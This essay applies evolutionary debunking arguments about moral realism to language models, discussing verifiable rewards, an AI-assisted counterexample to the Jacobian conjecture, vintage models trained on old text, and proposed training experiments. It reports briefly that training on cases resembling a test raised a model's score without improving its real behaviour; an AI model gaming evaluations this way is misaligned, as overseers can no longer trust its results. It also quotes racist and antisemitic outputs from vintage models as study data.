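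In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane quotes Joyce as assuming that an argument against moral beliefs fails if it would also show that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. Joyce therefore has to explain how arithmetic differs from morality.

### Counting lions

Joyce answers that we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. Clarke-Doane illustrates this with two creatures hiding behind bushes, with one lion to the left and another to the right. The creature that believes 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while the one that believes 1 + 1 = 0 is more likely to walk out and get eaten. The first creature seems to do better because 1 + 1 really is 2. By contrast, we can explain how valuing their children helped our ancestors without assuming that children are valuable.

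Clarke-Doane replies that the explanation doesn't need arithmetic either. Taken literally, "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about numbers, that the plus function applied to 1 and 1 gives 2. But the danger came from lions, and we can describe them without mentioning numbers. Suppose there is a lion on the left, and any lion on the left is that one. Suppose the same is true of the right, and no lion is on both sides. It follows that there is a lion and another lion, and that any lion on either side is one or the other. This inference is logically valid, and would be even if numbers didn't exist.

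Some critics objected that a truth about lions can't explain why it is useful in general to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, since the belief also helps with cliffs and berries. Clarke-Doane suggests explaining this with a logical truth that covers every kind of thing, but stating it requires a stronger logic, and he acknowledges that many philosophers find knowledge of that logic as puzzling as knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a pattern that yields a separate logical truth for lions, for cliffs and so on.

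Clarke-Doane also argues that Joyce's answer wouldn't be enough even if the explanation did assume arithmetic. We would then have evidence for arithmetic, because a well-supported theory would imply it. But we still wouldn't know why our beliefs about numbers are reliable, given that numbers have never affected anyone. He had already argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that the evolutionary challenge is as much a problem for mathematical realism as for moral realism.

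These replies defeat Joyce's answer as he stated it, but the mathematical and moral cases still differ. The creature that walked out was in danger because it was wrong about how many lions there were. A parent who sees no reason to feed a child may predict correctly that the child will starve. Selection therefore corrected mistakes about how many things there were, whether or not numbers exist. It also eliminated certain moral outlooks, but not because they caused false predictions.

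### Whether a faculty can vouch for itself

Berker discusses a similar contrast that Street draws between morality and perception. It is circular to argue that your ability to see chairs is reliable because there are six chairs around you and evolution gave you the ability to see them. Street prefers to argue that our ancestors could eat some objects and be injured or eaten by others, so those who detected objects accurately left more descendants. She grants that this argument is ultimately circular too, since biologists use their eyes, but thinks it gives us good reason to trust our senses.

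Berker thinks the second argument is no better than the first. He compares it to an imaginary history book's story of how people weeded out inaccurate books. In his view, we can't vindicate any basic faculty, including perception and deduction, without relying on that same faculty. We would have this problem even if all the evidence for evolution were a hoax, so he denies that evolution creates a special difficulty for moral beliefs.

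We can test some of our faculties against others, even though Berker is right that we can't step outside all of them at once. Vavova points out in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that we can check our eyes against our ears if we assume that our ears are reliable. Similarly, a stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so we learn that our eyes can mislead us in such cases. Koon's version of the debunking argument allows for such checks, since it applies only to beliefs that we can't corroborate with another faculty whose origin is less doubtful. He thinks our moral beliefs can't be corroborated in this way.

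A language model's abilities aren't basic faculties for its users. If a model predicts that a bridge will hold a ten-ton truck, an engineer can calculate the load without consulting the model. The engineer doesn't have to rely on the model's account of how carefully its textbooks were checked, which would be much like the story in Berker's book. So we can test a model's physics in a way that we can't test all our senses together. But we can only compare its moral answers with what people believe, and it learned those answers from people.

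### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova argues that our lack of an independent check on morality is a problem for the debunker. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, she asks whether we may rely on any moral beliefs when we respond to a debunking argument. If we may, we can argue, as Enoch does, that some of our evolved moral beliefs are true, such as that survival is good, and use those beliefs to correct others.

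If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, then for all we know morality is about throwing ourselves off cliffs. But then we also can't say evolution led us away from the moral truth, because we have no idea what that truth is. For example, we think an evolved suspicion of people who look different is a moral mistake only because we already think racial discrimination is wrong. Vavova concludes that the debunker hasn't given us good reason to think we are mistaken.

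One objection is that we can recognize a bad method without knowing the right answers. Suppose someone who knows no American history tries to identify the 19th president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. They can tell they have only about a 2% chance of being right. Vavova replies that they do know something about the subject, because they know that nothing connects the right answer with the name they drew. A debunker likewise has to show, rather than assume, that nothing connects evolution with moral truth.

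Koon replies that learning where our beliefs came from can be enough reason to stop trusting them. If we found out that aliens had implanted all our moral instincts to turn us into obedient slaves and consumers, we should stop trusting those instincts. We would only have to treat the idea that obedience is the highest good as one possibility among many, with no special claim to be true, rather than assume it is false.

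Koon seems right about the aliens. But Vavova distinguishes between having evidence that we are wrong and merely lacking independent proof that we are right, and this matters differently for people and models. People have to start by trusting some of their faculties, because if they needed independent proof of them all, they could believe nothing. Nobody has to trust a new machine in the same way. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer before using it without becoming sceptical about everything else.

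The training version of the argument requires only something like calibration. Its conclusion is that a model's moral judgments are no evidence of stance-independent truth, not that most of them are mistaken, so the debunker doesn't need to know which moral judgments are true. A chatbot that learned from us to condemn cruelty was almost certain to look reliable when judged by our own moral beliefs.

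Debunking arguments may also threaten beliefs about what counts as evidence. Every tiger we have met ate meat, and we take this as a reason to expect that the next one will too. Street thinks evolution favored this habit because it led to true beliefs about tigers, not because our ancestors perceived an independent fact about reasons. Vavova argues that if this explanation discredits our beliefs about reasons, the debunker can no longer offer us a reason to doubt morality.

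Koon answers with the example of Eric, who learns that a drug has distorted his judgment about both morality and evidence. Eric should suspend judgment about both, rather than keep his new moral beliefs on the grounds that he can no longer trust the rule that tells him to drop them. Street avoids the problem by also giving up realism about reasons for belief, which the course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) calls rather heroic.

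### What the world did to the writers

A model's concepts of number, electron and wrongness have the same immediate origin, since training kept each one because it helped predict text. Once we know what people wrote, the fact that "electron" helps predict it is no more evidence for electrons than the fact that "wrong" helps predict it is for moral facts. If this origin alone discredited the concept of wrongness, it would also discredit the concepts of number and electron.

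However, the way electrons behave constrained what people wrote about them. Engineers who were badly wrong about electrons could not have built working transistors. If electrons had behaved differently, instruments would have given different readings, physicists would have written different textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks would have learned different things. The model's beliefs about electrons are therefore good evidence about electrons. Everyday arithmetic is similar, because a shopkeeper who adds badly will eventually find that the cash doesn't match the accounts.

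This kind of correction works only where mistakes have noticeable effects. If a tide table is wrong, boats run aground and someone corrects the next edition, but nothing may ever expose a chronicler who invented a dead king's last words. A model may therefore know much more about tides than about what dying kings said, even though both are matters of fact.

Evidence can also correct some of what people write about ethics. If a writer says that it is fine to hook fish because they feel no pain, experiments on fish can show that the writer is wrong about pain. But if the writer says that fish do feel pain and it doesn't matter, no experiment will contradict this. Similarly, revolts in slave-owning societies showed that enslaved people hated their condition, but a slave owner could accept that and still deny that it made slavery wrong.

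A naturalist such as Copp can say that events do correct moral beliefs. If a rule is right when it helps a society meet its needs, a famine can show that a rule about sharing food was wrong. Events can then correct some moral beliefs much as they correct beliefs about bridges, provided that Copp has identified the right natural property, but the famine can't show that he has.

### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

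Developers can also correct the model directly by training it on verifiable rewards, so that a fluent mistake earns nothing.

The formula for approval training shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 10% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e⁵, or about 148, so the model then succeeds about 94% of the time. If raters had slightly preferred a fluent but invalid proof, the same amount of optimization would have made the invalid proof more common.

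These checks have limits even outside ethics. A unit test tries only some inputs, so a program can pass it and still fail on others. A proof checker is much stricter, but it checks only the statement someone typed in, which may not be the one they meant. In the empirical sciences, developers can reward predictions that match later measurements. That is slower and often expensive, but the result doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the prediction.

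A proof checker can process a moral argument too, but it confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It would accept that if all cruelty is wrong and tormenting a dog is cruel, then tormenting a dog is wrong, and also that if all kindness is wrong and feeding a dog is kind, then feeding a dog is wrong. An ethics exam with an answer key doesn't solve the problem, because the reward then depends on the moral views of whoever wrote the key.

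Training on proofs may still make a model better at spotting bad moral arguments. But the model wouldn't learn from proofs which moral premises to start from, and Shulman's plan to choose the best reasoners by their results on checkable questions has the same limitation.

### A counterexample that nobody had written down

The best evidence that a model has learned more than how people talk is a success that its training text didn't contain. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

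The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, inputs close together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too.

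A spiral parking ramp shows why this might fail. Nearby places on the ramp are above different spots on the ground, but places on different floors can be above the same spot. The conjecture implies that polynomial maps can't behave like this.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the three inputs renamed x, y and z, the outputs of the map are:

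- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). School algebra is enough to check this. For the second input, for example, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, but each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways. This is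 why three inputs share an output. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that verifications in Lean, another proof checker, appeared on the day of the announcement.

A model's statements about the conjecture can be much less reliable than its work with polynomials. Soon after the discovery, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, presumably repeating its training text. The conjecture was false even when that text was written, so Claude's answer was no evidence that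 the conjecture was true.

The discovery itself supports the view that Fable's concepts track what follows from the rules of algebra. If Fable had learned only how mathematicians talk about polynomials, it would have been very unlikely to help produce a map that passed the test. The counterexample follows from definitions in any textbook, so the information needed was in some sense already in the text, but nobody had drawn the conclusion. People also contributed. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

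### What a comparable success in ethics would be

A comparable result in ethics would be a moral claim that people had not accepted before and that anyone could confirm in an afternoon, whatever their moral views. Suppose a model wrote an argument that convinced nearly everyone that fish matter as much as dogs. The conclusion might be right, but people's agreement wouldn't confirm it in the way that substituting three numbers confirms the counterexample, because people can find a bad argument convincing.

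A model could also look for counterexamples to moral principles. To test the principle that anything is permissible if everyone affected gives informed consent, it might describe a man who fully understands what he is doing and agrees to become another man's slave for life. The principle implies that this slavery is permissible. Most people would rather give up the principle, but a committed defender could accept the slavery instead. A defender of the Jacobian conjecture can't respond to a counterexample in the same way, because that would mean denying arithmetic such as 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

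The closest equivalent would probably be a proof that several attractive principles can't all be true. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no way of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. A model might prove something similar about fairness or the value of future lives, and a proof checker could confirm it. That would be progress, because we would know we had to give up at least one of the principles, though we would still need moral judgment to decide which.

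*Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes G.E. Moore comparing moral mistakes to the mistake of someone who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because they took 5 + 7 to be 25. Moore thought the only difference was that it is much harder to persuade someone that they have made a mistake in ethics. But someone who gets 34 can discover the mistake by counting out pebbles and getting 21, while counting can't test the belief that fish don't matter.

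### What a checked proof leaves open

Clarke-Doane's challenge still applies to the claim that mathematical axioms describe objects that exist independently of us. A checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain axioms. The three inputs would give the same output whether numbers are eternal objects or a useful fiction, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and Fable's success at algebra is no evidence for realism about mathematics.

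Some mathematical questions are even more like moral ones. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Mathematicians have shown that it can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, though many realists think it must still be true or false. A proof checker can't settle it from those axioms, and any answer a model gave would probably depend on which mathematicians' work was in its training data.

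People can give up the idea that numbers exist independently and keep nearly everything they use mathematics for, including the counterexample and the shopkeeper's accounts. The checks directly support those uses, but they don't support the claim that numbers exist independently. A moral realist might argue that since nobody gives up mathematics because of such puzzles, nobody should give up morality either. But the realist wants to defend the claim that moral facts exist independently, and the checks don't support the corresponding claim about numbers.

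The comparison doesn't prove that Street is right to reject realism. Clarke-Doane imagines a man who describes a new species of bird and turns out to be a pathological liar. We stop believing what he told us about the bird, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on our attitudes. Moving from debunked beliefs to antirealism also requires the premise, which Street accepts, that the beliefs are justified.

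### How the concepts compare

The independent checks vary within both mathematics and ethics, so a simple division between facts and values would be misleading.

| What the model's concept is about | What corrected the people who wrote about it | What can check the model | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons | Measurements and devices that failed | New measurements | Parts of the theory that make no difference to any measurement |
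| Counting and algebra | Miscounts and failed proofs | Calculation and proof checkers | Whether numbers exist independently |
| Infinite sets | Contradictions and failed proofs | Proof checkers, once someone chooses axioms | Which axioms are true |
| Pain and consent | Injuries, behavior and what people reported | Later evidence about those affected | How much they matter morally |
| Wrongness | Other people's objections and inconsistencies in their own views | Consistency and human judgment | Whether the act is wrong, if realism is true |

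The concept of an electron withstands the debunking argument best overall, because electrons affect the instruments that physicists use to study them. If there were nothing like electrons, many experiments would have gone differently, so the results support the existence of electrons as well as particular claims about them. Particular claims in algebra can be checked even more strictly, but there is no check on whether algebraic objects exist. The argument therefore casts little doubt on what a model says about electrons or polynomials, and more on anything it says about the ultimate nature of numbers.

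The argument undermines the concept of wrongness most, unless a naturalist can show that wrongness consists of something like avoidable pain and so can be checked in the same ways. A model's claim that a barbed hook hurts a fish can be good evidence if researchers have studied the question. Its claim that using the hook is wrong also depends on how much the fish's pain matters, and only human judgment has corrected the model or the people who wrote its training text on that question.

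## Changing the training text to test the argument's premises

If nothing but human judgment has corrected what people write about wrongness, a model trained on text by writers with other moral views should learn other views. Debunkers have made a similar claim about evolution since Darwin, who imagined in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried females would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

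A realist can answer that creatures in a hive would live in very different circumstances, and that an act can be wrong in some circumstances and permissible in others. Darwin's example is a problem for realism only if the bee-people would also disagree with us about the same act in the same circumstances. Some debunkers still rely mainly on the claim that evolution could have given us different moral beliefs. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects arguments that rely only on natural selection's indifference to moral truth. He thinks a debunking argument can succeed if our moral outlook reflects arbitrary accidents of our ancestry, as the horizontal tail of a whale does.

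The philosopher Yeo objects that the evidence for such claims is weak because we can't observe or vary the evolutionary causes of morality. The doubts that Levy and Levy raised in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* weaken the evidence further. If it is unclear which moral tendencies selection gave us, we can't be sure which ones we would have lacked with a different history. Hopster advises debunkers to draw on other kinds of history as well.

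With a language model, researchers can repeat the training on different text and see whether the moral judgments change.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

The simplest change is to leave out everything written after a chosen date. Researchers have begun to train "vintage models" this way because asking an ordinary chatbot to pretend that it is 1910 doesn't have the same effect. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of what happened next, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the Second World War.

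The largest such model described so far is talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. If the two models give different answers to a moral question, the difference must come from the text or from chance in training.

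However, the two bodies of text differ in more than their opinions. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In a controlled test, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. So talkie might give a strange moral answer because people in 1930 held strange views, or because it learned from garbled pages.

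*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens come from books in Harvard's library. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that Göttlich's team in Zurich trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A family like this is especially useful because its members share a design and differ mainly in the date at which their training text ends. Göttlich and colleagues report that such models reproduce the normative judgments of their period more reliably than prompted modern ones, but their article gives no figures.

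Researchers have also trained vintage models in other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on pre-modern works in Classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several trained on Polish text written before 1918.

These models learned the views of people who got into print, not those of a whole society. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a newsletter article, notes that talkie's personas have occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. They resemble the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century. Comparing periods therefore partly means comparing who got published. If a model trained on text up to 1940 describes servants more kindly than one trained on text up to 1840, public opinion may have changed, or more servants may have written books.

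### How the present gets in

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern book, or an editor may have added a new introduction to an old one. An earlier version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and could list New Deal laws. The current version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their text, but still say that eliminating every leak is difficult.

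They tested several vintage models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. The vintage models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to events from every period. The cutoffs therefore mostly keep later facts out of the training text, even if some get through.

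Later training exposes talkie to more modern influence. To make it conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on exchanges based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give answers that the judge preferred. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations with another current model, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in the numbered-list style of a website.

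Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by requiring every answer in their conversational training to come from a passage written before 1913 and to use only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". However, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked, and a language model helped to choose which examples to keep. This selection could have removed answers for being old-fashioned without adding any modern words.

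Moral leaks are harder to detect than factual ones. If a model with a 1930 cutoff can describe the division of Germany, later information has leaked into it. But if its answers state that all races are equal, that view may come from a modern judge or from someone who wrote the same thing in 1905. A fair test of how old text affects moral judgment should therefore use models that have only been pretrained, or use a vintage model as the judge, as Levine and colleagues hope to do.

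### What talkie approves of

The most direct measurement of a vintage model's moral judgments comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied whether talking to the vintage model talkie would change how moral people think the past was. They had 240 participants try to predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5, so they first had to measure the models' verdicts.

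The researchers turned twelve questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences. For example, a 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The models completed a sentence that began with a married woman taking a paying job in those circumstances. For each sentence, a model gave a one-word judgment and then a reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times per sentence and generally counted the side the model took most often as its answer.

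The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions, whose topics included contraception, interracial marriage, women in high office and spanking. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages were unsuccessful because racial differences worked against harmony.

This fits the premise that training text explains moral judgments, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers deliberately chose contested questions, partly favoring those on which public opinion had changed a lot. A list that included poisoning a neighbor or breaking a promise would probably have produced more agreement. GPT-5.5 is also more capable than talkie and had different later training. It declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two options. They note that talkie's modern twin would allow a closer comparison, but they didn't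 use it.

They also checked whether talkie's answers matched those of people who had lived closer to its own time. On the eight questions taken from early Gallup polls, talkie gave the majority's answer to five. Random guessing would match at least five of eight majorities about 36% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of agreement. The polls are also an imperfect standard, because all of them were taken after talkie's cutoff, some by decades.

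*Wieszcz-XIX* includes a few samples from its Polish models. Two of them were given a period phrase about "the Jewish question". The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one imitated a demographic analysis with made-up, contradictory numbers. Given a neutral opening for a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. Because the prompt about Jews named the topic, the samples show that the models had learned the prejudice, but not how often it would affect an answer about something else.

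A better and fairly inexpensive experiment would be to give talkie and its twin a few hundred moral questions before either had any conversational training. The questions would include many that nobody in 1930 or today would find controversial. If the models disagreed mostly where writers of the two periods disagreed, that would be good evidence that the training text explains the models' disagreement. Realists could easily accept that result, since they already think that people in 1930 held some mistaken moral views and expressed them in writing.

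### Intervening on a finished model

Researchers can also change the moral views of an existing model, as Kutasov and colleagues (2026) did with older Claude models in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the model faced the dilemmas itself in the test. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. By contrast, training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score on it but not its results in separate audits.

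These results support the claim that text shapes a model's conduct, and they count against the idea that a model learns only a separate verdict for each kind of case. A realist might hope that models extend good reasons to new situations because the reasons are good. To test this, researchers would have to train another copy of the model on equally clear and well-written documents that defend a bad principle, such as that an employee should always put loyalty before honesty. If the model applied the bad principle just as widely, the explanation would be that models generalize from reasons whether or not they are sound.

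A more precise method is to edit one judgment at a time. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, adapted this method from research on factual knowledge, where an edit might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 moral edits, divided among four ethical theories. In one edit, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty", and in another, confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

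They compared five methods, mostly on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. One changes the parameters in a single layer, while another leaves the model unchanged and puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt. An edit counts as reliable if the new word becomes the model's most likely completion. Other prompts test whether the edit still holds when the prompt is reworded and whether it changes judgments it shouldn't.

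Many of these edits don't reverse a moral verdict. One concerns cheating, which can be both dishonest and creative. Another concerns funding wildlife conservation, which can protect both tourism and biodiversity. Even a complete reversal would be little evidence about moral realism. A surgeon could in principle change a person's moral views by damaging the brain, and nobody would conclude from this that the original views had been unfounded.

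Researchers could also test whether a model can correct a moral edit as well as a factual one. After editing the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they could ask it to compare this claim with everything else it believes about Paris, and see whether it changes its mind. They could do the same after teaching it that cheating is admirable. If it corrected both errors, the rest of what it had learned would be enough to expose an isolated error in ethics as well as in geography. But they could then edit its beliefs about honesty, fairness and trust to match. The model's new moral beliefs might no longer conflict with anything, whereas an equally thorough edit about the tower would still conflict with the street plan of Paris.

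### The same chance to reflect

None of these studies compares models that start from different views and have an equal opportunity to improve them. That comparison matters most because many realists expect careful reflection to bring people closer to the moral truth, wherever they start.

Suppose researchers train five models of the same design on text ending in 1860, 1890, 1920, 1950 and 2020, using equal amounts of text and a similar mixture of books, newspapers and court records. They record each model's verdicts on several hundred moral cases. Then they give every model the same factual information, such as experimental findings about pain in fish, and have it look for conflicts among its judgments and revise them until its judgments stop changing. They reward correct facts and valid logic, but nobody rates the moral conclusions. They repeat the process with the material in different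 orders to check whether the order affects the outcome.

Participants who talked to talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly, which is the right kind of conflict for this test. On reflection, a model could resolve it by giving up the harsh judgments or deciding that equality has exceptions. Realists who trust reflection should expect all five models to give up the harsh judgments. Debunkers should expect each model to give up whichever belief its training text supported less, so models with earlier cutoffs would more often keep the judgments and make exceptions to equality.

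If all five models did come to accept equality, the realist would still have to rule out the possibility that they agreed only because they shared sources. All of them would have been trained on the Bible, and even the one with the 1860 cutoff would have been trained on abolitionists' writings. Researchers could train another model on the same text without the abolitionists' writings and see whether reflection still led it to condemn slavery. If it did, it would have inferred that slavery is wrong from other things people believed, perhaps that suffering is bad and that enslaved people suffer. But its belief that suffering is bad would still come from human writers.

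Yakura and colleagues propose studying the effect of a single event by training two copies of a model with a 1930 cutoff on further text up to 1950, leaving the Second World War out of one copy's text. They want to see how people respond to the two models, but the design could also test how far moral views depend on history. Suppose only the copy trained on text about the war rejected racial hierarchy. A debunker would take this as a sign that our views depend on historical accident. A realist would reply that the war provided evidence of what racial hierarchy leads to. The text without the war would also be partly fictional, since almost everything written in those years refers to it, and the researchers would have no historical record to check it against.

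### Text without moral words

In another experiment, researchers would delete every passage containing moral words such as "wrong", "cruel", "duty" and "deserve", train a model on what remained, and then teach it the word "wrong" from perhaps twenty examples. They would then test how well it applied the word to new cases.

A naturalist should expect a model trained without the word "wrong" to learn it easily from examples. If wrongness consists of something like avoidable suffering, the model would already know a good deal about it from descriptions of hunger, injury and fear, and would need only to learn our word for it. Researchers could compare this with how quickly an identical model learned an invented word for some other grouping of acts, such as those that embarrass an uncle. If the model needed twenty examples to learn "wrong" and two thousand to learn the invented word, this would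 support the realists who think that wrongness is so natural a property that our words tend to refer to it.

A debunker would expect human opinion to remain in the text after the deletions. A story about a man who beats his horse may contain no moral vocabulary, but if his neighbors stop speaking to him and his daughter leaves home, a reader can tell what they think. Researchers could delete stories like this too, along with trials, apologies and quarrels. But the more of these they deleted, the less the model would learn about people. If it then failed to learn "wrong", we wouldn't know whether it lacked the moral concept or just a basic understanding of social life.

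Even if a model learned "wrong" quickly, there would be two possible explanations, because writers' concerns also affect which groupings of facts are easy to learn. Writers describe a horse's injuries in detail partly because they care about them. A model trained on text by people with no interest in pain might learn "wrong" as slowly as the invented word.

### Text from invented societies

In real text, writers often condemn an act because it hurts someone, so it is hard to tell whether a model is following the condemnation or the harm. Researchers could separate the two by writing texts about an invented island where people keep songbirds in dark boxes. In half of the texts, the birds stop eating and pull out their feathers, and in the other half they are healthy and return to the boxes by choice. Within each half, some texts come from islanders who condemn the practice and some from islanders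 who approve of it. Researchers would then train four models, one on each combination of the birds' condition and the islanders' judgment.

| Birds in the text | Islanders' attitude | Verdict if the model follows the islanders | Verdict if it follows the suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Condemn | Wrong | Wrong |
| Suffering | Approve | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Healthy | Condemn | Wrong | Acceptable |
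| Healthy | Approve | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. A debunker should expect the models to agree with the islanders at first, because training rewards them for predicting what the islanders wrote. After reflection, the models might instead judge acts by the suffering they cause, as some naturalists would hope. But this would persuade a debunker only if nothing else in the islanders' writing condemned causing pain. If the islanders disapproved of kicking dogs, for example, a model could reach the right verdict about birds by applying their own principle more consistently than they did.

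The hardest version of the test for the debunker would therefore use text from a society that describes pain accurately but treats it as a reason to do or avoid something only when it is one's own. If a model trained only on that society's writing concluded, after reflection, that it was wrong to hurt the birds, that opinion could not simply have been inherited from the text. Realists who think reason alone can reveal that pain is bad for anyone who feels it should predict this result. Street would presumably predict that the model would become more consistent but remain indifferent to the birds.

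Producing the text would be the main difficulty. TypewriterLM needed 54 billion tokens, far more than any team could write, so a current language model would have to write most of the islanders' books. That model learned from the writing of people who do mind when animals suffer, which might affect which details it included or how it described a bird's last hours. Adding a smaller amount of invented text to an ordinary model's training would be easier, but the model would then learn our morality as well as the islanders'.

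### What agreement would be worth

In any of these experiments, disagreement between models before reflection would confirm only that their judgments depend on human opinion. Disagreement after reflection would be harder to explain for realists who think reflection leads to the truth. But it wouldn't refute realism, which doesn't imply that people or models can find the moral facts.

If models agree about morality after reflection, how strongly this supports moral realism depends on what else could have produced the agreement. Suppose you think it equally likely that reflection leads to independent moral truths and that it only makes inherited attitudes more consistent. You give the models an 80% chance of agreeing in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, because they all learned from related human sources. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and should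 raise your confidence that reflection leads to the truth from 50% to only about 57%.

Now suppose the models share no sources, so you give them only a 10% chance of agreeing if reflection just tidies up attitudes. The ratio is then 8, and agreement should raise your confidence to about 89%. Failure to agree would also count more against realism, and should lower your confidence to about 18%, compared with 33% in the experiment with shared sources. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why ruling out shared sources would matter more than adding a sixth or seventh model.

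Training models on distant written traditions would help somewhat. A model trained on Classical Chinese and one trained on English from before 1913 would share much less text than talkie and its modern twin do. If both reached the same view about animals after reflecting separately, that would be more surprising than agreement between two English models. But a constructivist would also welcome the agreement, and Street could explain it by the writers' common evolutionary history, since writers in both traditions had parents, felt pain and belonged to groups that depended on cooperation.

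Even writers from unrelated species might agree on a rule against betrayal simply because it is useful to any creatures that live together. Agreement on a rule for treating outsiders who have nothing to offer in return would be better evidence, because it is harder to see how that rule would benefit the creatures who held it.

Testing Darwin's claim would require a large body of writing by a species that had evolved differently from us, and no such writing is available. A novelist could write the sermons and court records of Darwin's bees, and researchers could train a model on them, but the model would learn what a human thinks bees would say.
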